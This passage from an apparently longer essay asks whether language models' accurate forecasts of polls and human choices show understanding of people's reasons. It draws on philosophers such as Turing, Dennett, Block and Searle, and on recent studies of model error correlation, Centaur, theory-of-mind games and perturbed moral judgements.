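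Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how much such a correlation matters. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

share of questions both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each get 20% of a set of four-option questions wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%. When both were wrong, they would choose the same wrong answer about a third of the time. A model that predicted the other's answer by giving its own would therefore be correct 65% of the time.

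With a correlation of 0.46, both models are right on 71% of the questions and both are wrong on 11%. If they also choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as in Kim and colleagues' data, self-projection is correct 78% of the time, a 13-point gain even though the forecaster has learned nothing about the other model.

Part of the similarity may come from shared training text and correlated guessing, as Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest. But some wrong answers, like the longest bar in the American graph question, are tempting enough that they would attract models with quite different training.

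Choosing a model from another company helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues used classifiers that read a model's internal activity to judge whether statements were true. Errors correlated at 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. Confidence does not reliably reveal a shared mistake either. In a small sample of difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were confident in many of the wrong answers they shared.

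### Scoring only the questions on which models differ

A better test of whether a forecaster knows a particular model would count only the questions on which the two of them differ. Suppose models A and B answer 100 questions:

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 70 |
| Both wrong | 10 |
| Only A right | 5 |
| Only B right | 15 |

Suppose B predicts perfectly which questions it will get right and forecasts that A will get the same ones right. Its forecasts about A are correct on the 80 questions where the two models' results match and wrong on all 20 where they differ. Forecasts based on A's particular strengths would be much more accurate on those 20, even if their total score were no higher.

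In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to forecast whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activity as it read the question or another model's. Across all questions, the model's own activity gave no consistent advantage. But pairs of the three models studied were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so one model's activity was a good substitute for another's. On questions where only one of the two models was right, the model's own activity gave better forecasts for facts, by about 5%, but still no advantage for maths.

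A plausible reason is that whether a model remembers a fact depends on its own training, while any model can estimate the difficulty of a maths problem from its text. The advantage is small, and it comes from a classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The model itself may be unable to express that information in words.

Leaving out the shared questions doesn't guarantee that self-knowledge will appear. Song and colleagues found no self-knowledge when they used only the 294 of their 1,048 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of models disagreed. But their filter was looser, because 19 of the 21 models could still agree on a pair that passed it. A forecaster could do well on such pairs by following the majority, so choosing the questions separately for each forecaster and target is safer.

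A forecaster with information about how the questions were chosen could get a perfect score by always forecasting the opposite of its own result. To prevent this, the evaluator should mix the chosen questions with others and score the chosen ones separately. For the same reason, Ashuach and colleagues trained their classifiers on all the questions and used the selection only for scoring.

The baseline also changes: in the example, A is wrong on 15 of the 20 questions where the models differ, so always forecasting failure would be correct 75% of the time. Ashuach and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how often a forecaster gives a higher probability of success to a question the target got right than to one it got wrong. A forecaster that gives every question the same probability scores 50%.

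Models are also more likely to differ on questions they are unsure about, and may answer those differently if asked again. If A gets a question right in half of its attempts, a single recorded success is mostly luck, and no forecaster could have reliably predicted it. The evaluator should therefore ask each question several times and keep only those on which A and B differ consistently. That could leave few questions from an ordinary benchmark, so the test needs to start with a large set.

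## Is correct prediction ever enough for understanding?

A score records only which forecasts came true, however carefully an evaluator chooses the questions, so the clerk and the pollster in the boiling water example would still tie. Philosophers have argued since 1950 about whether correct outputs can ever show that a system thinks or understands. Most of them were considering conversation, which demands much more of a system than giving a percentage does, so not all of their arguments apply to forecasts.

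### Turing's oral exam

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether a machine could do well in his imitation game. He argued that if the answer to the first question depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", a Gallup poll could settle it, which he considered absurd. He expected that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions.

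Turing did not think that every humanlike output showed understanding. A critic, Professor Jefferson, had objected that a machine would have to write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied by imagining an oral exam, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well in a line that compares someone to a summer's day, and the candidate answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the candidate says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the candidate explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing thought that if a machine could keep this up, Jefferson would not dismiss it as "an easy contrivance", like a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

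In Turing's imagined oral exam about a sonnet, the examiner learns most by changing a word and asking what follows. An evaluator can't do this with an ordinary poll forecast, because the forecaster gives a figure such as 60% and answers no further questions. Someone could therefore accept Turing's argument and still think that an accurate forecast is no better evidence of understanding than a recording of someone reading the sonnet.

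In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) kept the questioning but replaced the people with nine language models. One model tried to pass as another, and a copy of the imitated model acted as the judge. The judge made up its questions during the conversation, so the imitator could not have memorized a fixed set. The scores ranked the models much as standard benchmarks do, although the judges relied partly on style.

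Mitropolsky and colleagues also point out that an able imitator can fail because it lacks a single fact. If every copy of a model stores a password and the judge asks for it, an outsider will fail however capable it is. Similarly, a forecaster might know exactly why people get the boiling water question wrong but misjudge how many do so in a town she has never visited. A wrong percentage is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster doesn't understand the people.

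### Dennett on believers and predictors

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argued that something really does have beliefs if the "intentional strategy" predicts its behaviour reliably and in quantity. People usually use this strategy to predict one another. They treat someone as a rational agent, work out what that person ought to believe and want, and expect the person to act accordingly. The strategy must also predict things we didn't already know. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it wants to remain at the centre of the civilized world, but we already knew it would.

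Dennett's theory is about the system whose behaviour someone predicts. Smolin and Wilder came close to his strategy when they predicted a model's answers from its apparent estimate of a patient's risk. On his view, their success is evidence that the model has beliefs about the patient, but it is not evidence that the model understands why doctors disagree about such patients.

Dennett didn't think that successful predictors necessarily understand what they predict. "Having a good strategy is one thing; knowing why it works is another," he wrote. In his example, astrology works on some people, so astrologers can forecast those people's lives, but they might have no useful opinion about why their method succeeds.

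He also discussed an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians are such good physicists that they can predict human behaviour by calculating the movements of particles. They foresee every motion of a stockbroker's finger as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, and they would get a perfect score on any forecasting test. But if they don't see that the stockbroker could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern.

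The pattern they miss includes what Dennett calls pivot points, where what people do depends on whether they hold a particular belief, regardless of how else they are alike or different. The boiling water question is probably one, since most answers depend on whether a person thinks that more fire must mean more heat. A forecaster could predict the total correctly from the townspeople's ages and education without identifying that belief.

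Dennett's discussion of thermostats raises another difficulty for forecasts. We can say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, but the same device, connected differently, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Because it has so few inputs and outputs, little makes its internal states about temperature. If it could also see people shivering, order fuel and check the windows for draughts, it would be much harder to put to another use, and we would have more reason to say that it had beliefs about heat.

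A forecaster that produces only percentages is closer to the simple thermostat. Suppose it predicts 60% whenever a question has a short, tempting wrong answer. It would be right about the boiling water but would give the same number for such a question about state capitals or fractions, and nothing would connect the number to what people think about water. Forecasts for different groups and under different conditions would make it more plausible that the forecaster had information about this particular disagreement.

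### Prediction as compression

Sutskever argues that a predictor must understand what produced a text to predict it well enough. In the 2023 interview with Patel, he accepted that next-token prediction is statistics, but argued that a system can compress those statistics, or store them in less space, only by understanding what in the world gives rise to them. The imaginary program EQUATION, for example, compresses a long table of falling distances into a short formula.

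The argument is strongest when there is far more to predict than a system could store. Human writing as a whole is too large to store, so training on it might well force a model to learn something about people's reasons. But the result of one poll takes up almost no space, and a model would save very little by replacing it with an explanation. Sutskever could be right that models understand a good deal about people, but a correct poll forecast could still come from memory.

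When Sutskever spoke to Patel again in November 2025, he described models' ability to generalize as inadequate. He suggested that developers who want good results at a model's release choose training that resembles the tests, which could help explain why models do better on tests than in real use. In 2023 he had said only that predicting well enough requires understanding, and a high test score may not show that a model predicts well enough.

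### Block's machine

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that would converse perfectly but have "the intelligence of a toaster". People could type only a finite number of conversations in an hour, so Block imagines a huge team of programmers writing down all those in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. At each turn, the machine finds a recorded conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line, so the intelligence in its replies belongs entirely to the programmers.

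Block compares it to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, then uses the second's reply against the first, and so on. Both opponents face brilliant play, but Jones contributes none of it. The clerk who reads 60% off last year's poll is in much the same position, because the townspeople and the pollsters did the work.

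Block argued only that some ways of producing the right behaviour rule out intelligence. He accepted that Martians whose minds worked quite differently from human minds could be intelligent, and he admitted that he couldn't say exactly what his machine lacked.

One objection is that nobody could build such a table. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, which would allow 10¹⁵⁰⁰ different conversations of 100 sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence.

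In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, Shieber (2006) accepts that a machine could logically pass the test by looking up stored replies in a table, but argues that this makes no practical difference. He estimates that the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits of information, but generously allows for 10²⁰⁰. Each additional bit of conversation doubles the number of possible conversations, so a table of that size could only cover conversations of up to about 670 bits. At about five bits per English word, that is roughly 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Repeated tests with randomly chosen questions would expose any machine that relied on such a table. If a system replied sensibly in more than three quarters of 1,000 tests, the chance that it could handle less than half of all possible conversations would be about one in 10²⁷.

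### A table of percentages

Shieber's reply is much weaker for forecasts. By his estimate, a twenty-word poll question contains about 100 bits, and a forecast to the nearest percentage point adds fewer than 7. A table of a million questions and their results would take up about 13 megabytes. But a table of every possible twenty-word question would need around 10³⁰ entries, more than any existing computer could store, so a real table would have no entry for most new questions.

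However, a forecaster can often do well without an exact entry, because the right percentage for one question may be nearly right for a similar one, whereas a reply to one remark is usually useless as a reply to another. Old results were a good guide to the repeated British questions, and matching questions by meaning sometimes worked as well as recent language models. Block suggested that a more practical machine could combine some stored conversations with a bag of tricks. A forecaster that found the closest match in a collection of old polls would be a machine of this kind, and someone could build it today.

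Asking more questions would rule out luck, but not the method of looking up similar polls. A forecaster who picks at random among 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% will come within 10 points of the result about one time in five, because one of those forecasts is always that close. The chance of doing so on twenty questions in a row is roughly one in 100 trillion. But a forecaster who looks up similar polls could succeed on all twenty if the questions resembled old ones.

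New events are a bigger problem. Block noted that his machine could avoid discussing current affairs by imitating someone like Robinson Crusoe who had heard no news for 25 years. But an evaluator can ask a forecaster how people will divide over last week's proposal. A forecaster that pleads ignorance will score badly, and so will one that relies on the nearest old question, unless that question happens to be a good guide.

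Questions with changed details are even harder to cover with a table. Suppose a proposal to open the town pool on Sundays has twenty yes-or-no details, such as whether the pool opens before noon and whether the local priest supports the plan. That makes 1,048,576 versions of the proposal. A computer could store a forecast for each in less than a megabyte, but nobody will conduct a million polls to fill the table. The nearest polled version might be a poor guide to an unpolled one, because changing the opening time could win over many more opponents than changing the colour of the tickets.

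Someone could fill in the missing results by working out how the townspeople would react. But that person would have to understand the townspeople, and the table would only pass on the results, like Block's machine. So the reply that no table could cover new questions holds for forecasts when the questions vary in ways that matter to people. In that case, the table is limited by how many polls people have taken rather than by storage space.

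### Objections that no score could answer

Some philosophers would doubt that a system understands even if it answered every version of the question correctly. John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English instructions for matching the symbols by shape. People pass him more symbols, and he follows the instructions to choose which ones to pass back. Without knowing it, he is answering questions about stories as well as a native speaker would, yet he doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a computer running the same program would have nothing he lacked in the room.

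Searle's main target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues that could answer questions about things a story left out, so his argument isn't about memorized answers. If the program was told that a man in a restaurant got a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, it could infer that he didn't eat it. Searle accepted that the program gave the right answers but denied that it understood anything.

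Critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room, including the rules and the stacks of symbols, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and work entirely in his head. He would then contain the whole system but still not know that any of the symbols referred to hamburgers. Critics can say that a second system inside the man understands Chinese, but Searle thought this assumed what they were trying to prove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle 's 2010 statement of his conclusion was in terms of consciousness and intentionality, which is the property of being about something.

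Suppose someone passes the boiling water question, written in Chinese, into Searle's room, and the man inside hands back the symbols for 60%. Asked what would happen if every household used a thermometer, he hands back a lower figure and an excellent explanation. Searle would say that the man understands none of it. If Searle is right, forecasts, essays and oral exams all fail to establish understanding, so his argument gives an evaluator no reason to prefer one to another. An evaluator can still test whether a model has the abilities that separate the pollster from the clerk, without settling whether it understands in Searle's sense.

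*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. If this is right, correct forecasts of survey answers are especially poor evidence of understanding. Survey answers are themselves text, so a system might learn which answers tend to follow which questions without learning what either is about.

Their argument's implications for today's assistants are less clear, because post-training lets these assistants learn from more than text alone. Whether this gives them access to meaning is debatable. Collins's concept of interactional expertise suggests that a person can learn a great deal through conversation about work he has never done, but such a person already knows what most of the words mean.

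### Knowing what depends on what

Several philosophers who study knowledge take a position between these two camps, holding that understanding requires a particular kind of prediction. According to Stephen Grimm, to understand why something happens is to grasp what it depends on, so that one can anticipate how changing one thing would alter another. EQUATION has some of this ability, since changing the strength of gravity in its formula gives the distance an object would fall on the Moon. LOOK-UP can't do this because it has no measurements from the Moon and no formula in which to change gravity.

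Alison Hills, who writes mainly about moral understanding, holds that understanding requires several abilities. A person who understands why an act is wrong can explain why in her own words and can reach the right conclusion about a similar case where the reasons differ slightly. If a trustworthy friend only tells her that the act is wrong, she may know this without being able to do either. Similarly, a forecaster can know that 60% of a town will say yes without understanding why.

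Catherine Elgin adds that an account can provide understanding without being strictly true. Physicists explain how gases behave by imagining molecules that take up no space. A pollster might divide the town into two camps, although no two people in either camp think exactly alike. The simplification does no harm as long as it leads to the right conclusions about what would change people's answers.

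Applied to forecasting, these ideas suggest a criterion: a forecaster understands a disagreement to the extent that it can say what would shift it, for whom, and why. Suppose that of every 100 townspeople, 60 say that the water gets hotter. The pollster has found that 45 of them think more fire must mean more heat, 10 took "hotter" to mean "boiling harder", and 5 ticked the wrong box. He can then make forecasts like these:

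| Change | Who would switch to no | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Every household puts a thermometer in the pot | Most of the 45 | They would see that the temperature stays the same |
| The question asks about "temperature" instead of "hotter" | Most of the 10 | They already know that the temperature stays the same |
| The pollster asks everyone again | Most of the 5 | They never meant to say yes |

The clerk can't make any of these forecasts. Someone who had read that demonstrations usually change about 40 answers in 100 might predict the thermometers' effect on the total, but wouldn't know which people would change their minds.

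The reason matters because a forecaster can know who will change their answers without knowing why. Suppose the town hears a talk about boiling, and keen cooks are more likely than others to change their answers afterwards. A forecaster who had only noticed this would expect the same difference next time. A forecaster who knew that the cooks had checked at home with their own thermometers would expect the difference to shrink if everyone had a thermometer. An evaluator can therefore check the further forecasts an explanation leads to, instead of judging whether the explanation sounds good.

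Sometimes the correct forecast is that a person's view would not change. New figures on the cost of Sunday opening will not persuade someone who objects because Sunday is a day of rest, and a forecaster who understands the objection will predict this.

The criterion concerns understanding of the people, but the same idea applies to understanding of the subject. If the pot had a sealed lid, a higher flame would make the water hotter, because the trapped steam would raise the pressure, which raises the boiling point. The physics teacher can explain this, but the pollster can't because they don't know the physics.

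Dennett could accept most of this, because a forecaster who meets the criterion has found the pivot points. Block could object that a big enough table might contain the answers to these questions too. This is logically possible, so passing the test can't prove understanding. But passing is much better evidence of understanding than a correct percentage, because the forecaster is less likely to have seen the answers. The evidence gets stronger as the changes become less like anything researchers have already tried.

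A person may also understand more than he can put into words. An experienced shopkeeper may know which customers a price rise would drive away but be unable to explain how. Hills would say that the shopkeeper lacks part of understanding, but the shopkeeper's forecasts deserve some credit. Language models tend to have the opposite problem, since they can produce a fluent explanation of almost anything. An evaluator should therefore give more weight to a model's correct forecasts about changed conditions than to the explanations that come with them.

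A model can meet one part of the criterion better than another. In the survey experiments, GPT-4 predicted what would shift opinion better than it predicted whose opinion would shift.

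## Which tests can tell a grasp of reasons from a memory of answers?

To apply this criterion, an evaluator needs questions that a model can't answer by recalling a poll or copying the result of a similar one. Researchers have devised several kinds of test with such questions, mostly for purposes other than forecasting polls.

### Predicting opinions from unrelated ones

A model can often predict a person's opinion by finding a similar question that the person has already answered. Someone who wants a higher tax on petrol will probably want one on diesel too. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (Ma and Powell, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o depends on this similarity. Ma and Powell asked 376 Americans how strongly they agreed with 64 statements on a wide range of social issues, and used a separate model to measure how similar the statements were in meaning.

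Some opinions on different subjects go together. People who wanted the government to prioritize climate change also tended to agree that more guns are bad for society, with a correlation of 0.58. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a person's answer to one statement and asked for the answer to another, it reproduced such links fairly well. The correlations implied by its answers correlated with the real ones at 0.80 across all 2,016 pairs of statements, and at 0.77 across pairs with little similarity in meaning. But GPT-4o made the links far too strong. Its correlations clustered near −1 and 1, while the real ones ranged from −0.65 to 0.76.

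Ma and Powell also had GPT-4o predict each participant's exact answer on a five-point scale from eight of that person's other answers. To estimate roughly how accurate such predictions could be, they trained a statistical model on the same kind of data.

| Answers used for the prediction | GPT-4o | Statistical model | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight similar statements | 45.2% | 49.6% | 29.4% |
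| Eight dissimilar statements | 41.9% | 45.5% | 29.4% |

In both rows, GPT-4o achieved about 78% of the statistical model's improvement over chance. This suggests that GPT-4o did worse with the dissimilar statements mostly because they contained less useful information.

This is good evidence that GPT-4o doesn't just match similar questions, but weaker evidence that it knows people's reasons. In the United States, opinions on climate and guns both follow party lines. A model could guess a person's party from one answer and then recall the party's position on the other issue. The researchers also chose the dissimilar statements that best predicted the target in the human data, so GPT-4o didn't have to work out which opinions were relevant.

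Links that don't follow party lines would make a better test. Ma and Powell mention earlier research that linked people's willingness to vaccinate to whether they thought natural things were better than artificial ones, and to their beliefs about the role of "balance" in health. A model that predicted such a link without having been trained on the research would need some grasp of why people distrust vaccines.

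### New tasks for a model of human choices

An evaluator can also test a model on an experiment that its training left out. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) describes Centaur, a model that Binz, Akata and colleagues built for such tests. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In a typical experiment, a person repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and sees how many points each choice earns. Centaur reads the instructions and the person's choices so far, then predicts the next choice.

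The researchers used a logarithmic score. The table converts their average scores into the typical probability that each model gave to the choice a person made, so higher is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialized psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot machine task with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
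| Logic questions based on a law school admission test | 19% | 15% | none |

The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets but kept the structure of the task. Adding a third option was a larger change, because the training data included tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The logic questions differed most from the training data, and Centaur's result on them is the least impressive. They came from an admission test whose questions normally have five options, so an even guess would give each about 20%. Centaur may have beaten Llama mainly by being less confident in wrong predictions.

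Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, doubted that Centaur understood the tasks even where it predicted well. They took the four tasks it predicted best and deleted the instructions, leaving only the record of what each person saw and did. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four. It also beat them on all four when the instructions were replaced with one to always output the letter J, although a model that followed this instruction would have predicted J every time. When they deleted everything except the sequence of keys each person pressed, Centaur still beat the specialized models on two of the four tasks. An earlier paper, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, had removed only the crucial information from the instructions, so Centaur could have inferred it from the remaining text.

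People's choices follow patterns, such as staying with one key or alternating between two, and Centaur can predict many choices from these patterns without any description of the task. The order to output J is a less convincing test, because Centaur is meant to predict what a person will do, and a record of the person pressing other keys is good evidence that the person wasn't following that order. Centaur also did significantly better with the true instructions on all four tasks, so the instructions helped it, though Liu and Ding suggest this may be because those instructions resembled its training data.

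*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur does not explain how people decide. It argues that such a model would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data unrelated to thinking. If so, Centaur's predictions would be just as accurate, but their accuracy would be poor evidence that it grasps people's reasons.

An evaluator could apply Liu and Ding's method to polls by deleting the survey question and leaving only the answer options. If the forecast hardly changes, the model wasn't using the question.

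Centaur's training data didn't follow the same people across experiments, so the model could not learn from it how a person's behavior in one task predicts their behavior in another. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) gave 601 people six tasks each, from a set of 12 that involved learning from rewards, weighing risks and delays, finding patterns, or dealing with other people. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, to predict a person's choices in one task from the same person's choices in another.

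The researchers tested whether the model used information about the individual by swapping in another person's record. On tasks about risk and delay, the model's error on a logarithmic measure was 0.790 with the right person's record, 0.858 with someone else's and 0.889 with no record. On tasks about finding patterns, swapping the record made almost no difference (0.780 against 0.786). The model had probably learned something about people's taste for risk or their patience, which helps to predict their choices but explains only a little about why they make them.

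The gains were much smaller on the 12 tasks that the researchers left out of training. The new model's average error on them was only about 0.006 lower than that of a version of Centaur rebuilt on Qwen3 8B, and its error was higher on three of them.

### Changing a detail in a familiar story

Psychologists use a short story to test whether children realize that other people can be wrong. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look when she returns. Someone who relies on self-projection will say the box, because that is where the marble is. The test measures part of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and want.

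*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) reviews how language models have done on such stories. GPT-4 solved 75% of them in a 2024 study by Michal Kosinski, but Tomer Ullman had shown in 2023 that small changes to the stories made models do much worse. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes one such change, in which the containers are transparent and anyone can see what is inside. Models ignored this detail and gave absurd answers. The original stories are probably in the models' training data, so the models could have learned how they usually end.

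Ackerman therefore designed a game in which models have to act on what others believe. A model and its teammate play against two opponents. Characters enter and leave a room while others move objects between containers, and the model then learns which player will have to name the contents of, say, the bag. A correct answer earns a point, and telling another player what is in the bag loses half a point. So the model should tell its teammate only when the teammate has missed a change and would answer wrongly.

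Ackerman tested 28 models. Those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance when they had to act without writing out their reasoning. The most recent models matched human players at judging what others knew, and the best ones were nearly perfect when they could reason in writing first. The models were worse at recognizing when they had missed something themselves, and none did notably better than chance at this without written reasoning.

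Ackerman also made the scenes longer. Extra events that changed nobody's beliefs had little consistent effect on models that answered immediately, but extra changes of belief made successful models less accurate. We would expect this pattern if the models were tracking beliefs, but have no obvious reason to expect it if they were recalling a similar story. The comparison with people is rough, since only ten took part and Ackerman recruited them through online groups interested in AI alignment.

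In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can coordinate without communicating. Two players each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win by choosing the same word. For a baker and a gardener, the words might be "oven", "spade", "seed" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, they should choose "seed", which suits them both. If only the baker knows, she should choose "spade", since the gardener has no reason to think of baking. If neither knows, both should ignore their own professions and choose "time".

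Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choices almost every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. It struggled when neither did, unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. In games where one player knew the other's profession, most of the other 13 models reached the expected match only about 20–30% of the time, compared with about 6% for random players. Most failures occurred because the player who knew more didn't account for what the other didn't know, another case of the curse of knowledge.

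There were only ten sets of professions and words. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, so it may have done well partly because the words fitted its own associations. In both games, a player's beliefs follow from what the prompt says that player saw or was told. People's opinions about vaccines or Sunday opening come from years of experience that no prompt describes, so a model that passes these tests may still not understand well why people hold those opinions.

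### Explaining an idea and using it

A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly will usually assume the pupil can recognize one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this assumption is reasonable because people misunderstand ideas in only a few ways. A pupil who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will give a wrong definition and write wrong haikus. A small set of well-chosen questions, which the researchers call a keystone, can therefore reveal whether a person has misunderstood.

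A model might misunderstand an idea in ways that no person would, and then the keystone would not reveal the mistake. The researchers use *f* for the model's interpretation, which labels every possible statement or example as correct or incorrect, and *f\** for the right interpretation. A model has Potemkin understanding if *f* agrees with *f\** on every keystone question but differs from it somewhere else. The name comes from the fake villages said to have been built to impress visitors.

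The researchers asked seven models to define 32 ideas from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. But after defining an idea correctly, they misjudged about 27% of examples of it and failed 40% of the tasks that required writing or editing an example. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce words that rhymed, and then recognized that its words didn't rhyme.

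These rates are hard to interpret without scores for people on the same tasks, which Mancoridis and colleagues did not report. They only gave examples of mistakes that they thought no person who understood the relevant idea would make. Many people can define the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it) but fail to notice it in an online post. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also much older than today's best.

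Ackerman found a similar gap between stating a belief and acting on it. Models were right 99.7% of the time when asked to state what a teammate falsely believed was in a container. When they had to decide immediately whether to inform the teammate, they were right only 64% of the time on scenes that contrasted true and false beliefs, where guessing would give 50%. They often told teammates things the teammates already believed. Accuracy rose to 97% when Ackerman listed what each player knew or believed, so the models could follow the rules but had trouble working out a belief and using it in a single step.

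Forecasts of disagreement can fail in the same way. In the simulated World Values Survey, a model wrote that boys benefit more from university but predicted that a man with this view would disagree with it. If a model gives noise as the reason people oppose Sunday opening, it should also predict more support for a proposal that bans loud music.

### Training a model on an ideology

Developers can fine-tune a model to express the opinions of a political camp. In *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) examined whether such training produces more than surface imitation. They fine-tuned five versions of each of three small models on politicians' statements, party manifestos and bills from the United States Congress. The five versions were progressive left, left-wing, centrist, right-wing and conservative right.

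The differences between neighbouring positions are the most informative. The researchers define the progressive left as demanding immediate and uncompromising reform, and the left wing as pursuing similar goals in stages. A model that had learned the reasons behind both positions would know that a compromise on fossil fuels might satisfy the left wing and anger the progressives, while a model that had learned only to sound left-wing couldn't reliably distinguish the two.

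Training moved distant positions further apart. On the Political Compass, an online quiz that scores economic views from −10 to 10, the average gap between the progressive and centrist versions was 2.4 points when the researchers only prompted the models and 7.4 points after training. But the progressive and left-wing versions differed by only 1.0 point, and the conservative and right-wing versions by 1.9. Neither difference was statistically significant.

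The researchers also asked each version whether it would co-sponsor 1,000 bills. They used its choices to place it on a scale, based on real politicians' co-sponsorships, from 0 (most progressive) to 1 (most conservative). This is a better test of reasons because the models had been trained to identify what bills were about, but not to decide whether to support them. The five versions of Mistral scored in the right order, from 0.23 to 0.79. Llama's progressive and left-wing versions scored almost the same, at 0.26 and 0.28.

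Paschalides and colleagues conclude that training can teach a model fairly subtle political positions. However, their prompts stated the party of each bill's sponsor, so a model could have supported its own side's bills without considering their contents. To rule this out, researchers could present the same bill once with a Democratic sponsor and once with a Republican. They could also remove the sponsor's party and add a compromise that only one of two neighbouring positions would accept.

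### Changing one premise and asking people again

Models can give the same answers as people but attribute different motives. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, had five models and two groups of people judge a physician who either kept silent about fraudulent billing or reported it. The models ranked the physician's moral character in the same order as people did, but they saw whistleblowers as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. In four of the five models, competitive motives were also less closely related to judgements of character than they were in people.

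If people then learned that the physician reported the fraud to ruin a rival, many would probably think less of the physician. A model that gives little weight to competitive motives would underestimate this change, even though its original forecast could have been right.

Schröder and colleagues used changes of this kind to test models' moral judgements. They took 30 short descriptions of behaviour and changed a few words in each, sometimes a single letter, to give it a very different meaning. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the changed descriptions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets.

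| Original behaviour | Change | People's average rating | GPT-4o mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | Rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |

On the original descriptions, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the changed descriptions, the correlations were between 0.46 and 0.64. People's average ratings moved by 2.20 points, compared with 1.25 for Centaur, 1.18 for the Llama model it was built on, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 0.42 for GPT-4o mini. An evaluator who used only the original descriptions would have thought all four models judged behaviour much as people do.

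The changes also affected how much people disagreed. The standard deviation of their ratings was 2.2 when the campaign was for wrongfully convicted prisoners and 2.9 when it was for rightfully convicted ones. A forecaster who predicted only the average rating would have missed this difference.

All four models are now old, and newer ones may notice such changes. The models also gave their own ratings and were not asked to forecast people's, which they might have done better. To test forecasts of disagreement, an evaluator could adapt the method like this:

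1. Choose a question that divides people and write several versions, each changing one premise. Some changes should matter to only one camp, and some should matter to nobody. At least one should look minor but reverse the meaning.
2. Ask the model to forecast the answer distribution for every version, and to say which groups would move and why. Record its forecasts before collecting any answers.
3. Put the versions to real people, assigning each person to one version at random.
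4. Score the predicted shifts separately from the predicted split on the original question, and compare them with a baseline that predicts no shift.

Suppose a town votes on opening its pool on Sundays. One forecaster remembers an accurate poll on the original proposal and predicts the same result for every version of it. Another has no poll but knows why people support or oppose the plan.

| Proposal | Actual support | Forecast from the old poll | Forecast from people's reasons |
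|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66% | 66% | 56% |
| The pool opens only after church services | 80% | 66% | 70% |
| Entry costs twice as much on Sundays | 48% | 66% | 38% |
| Sunday tickets are a different colour | 66% | 66% | 56% |

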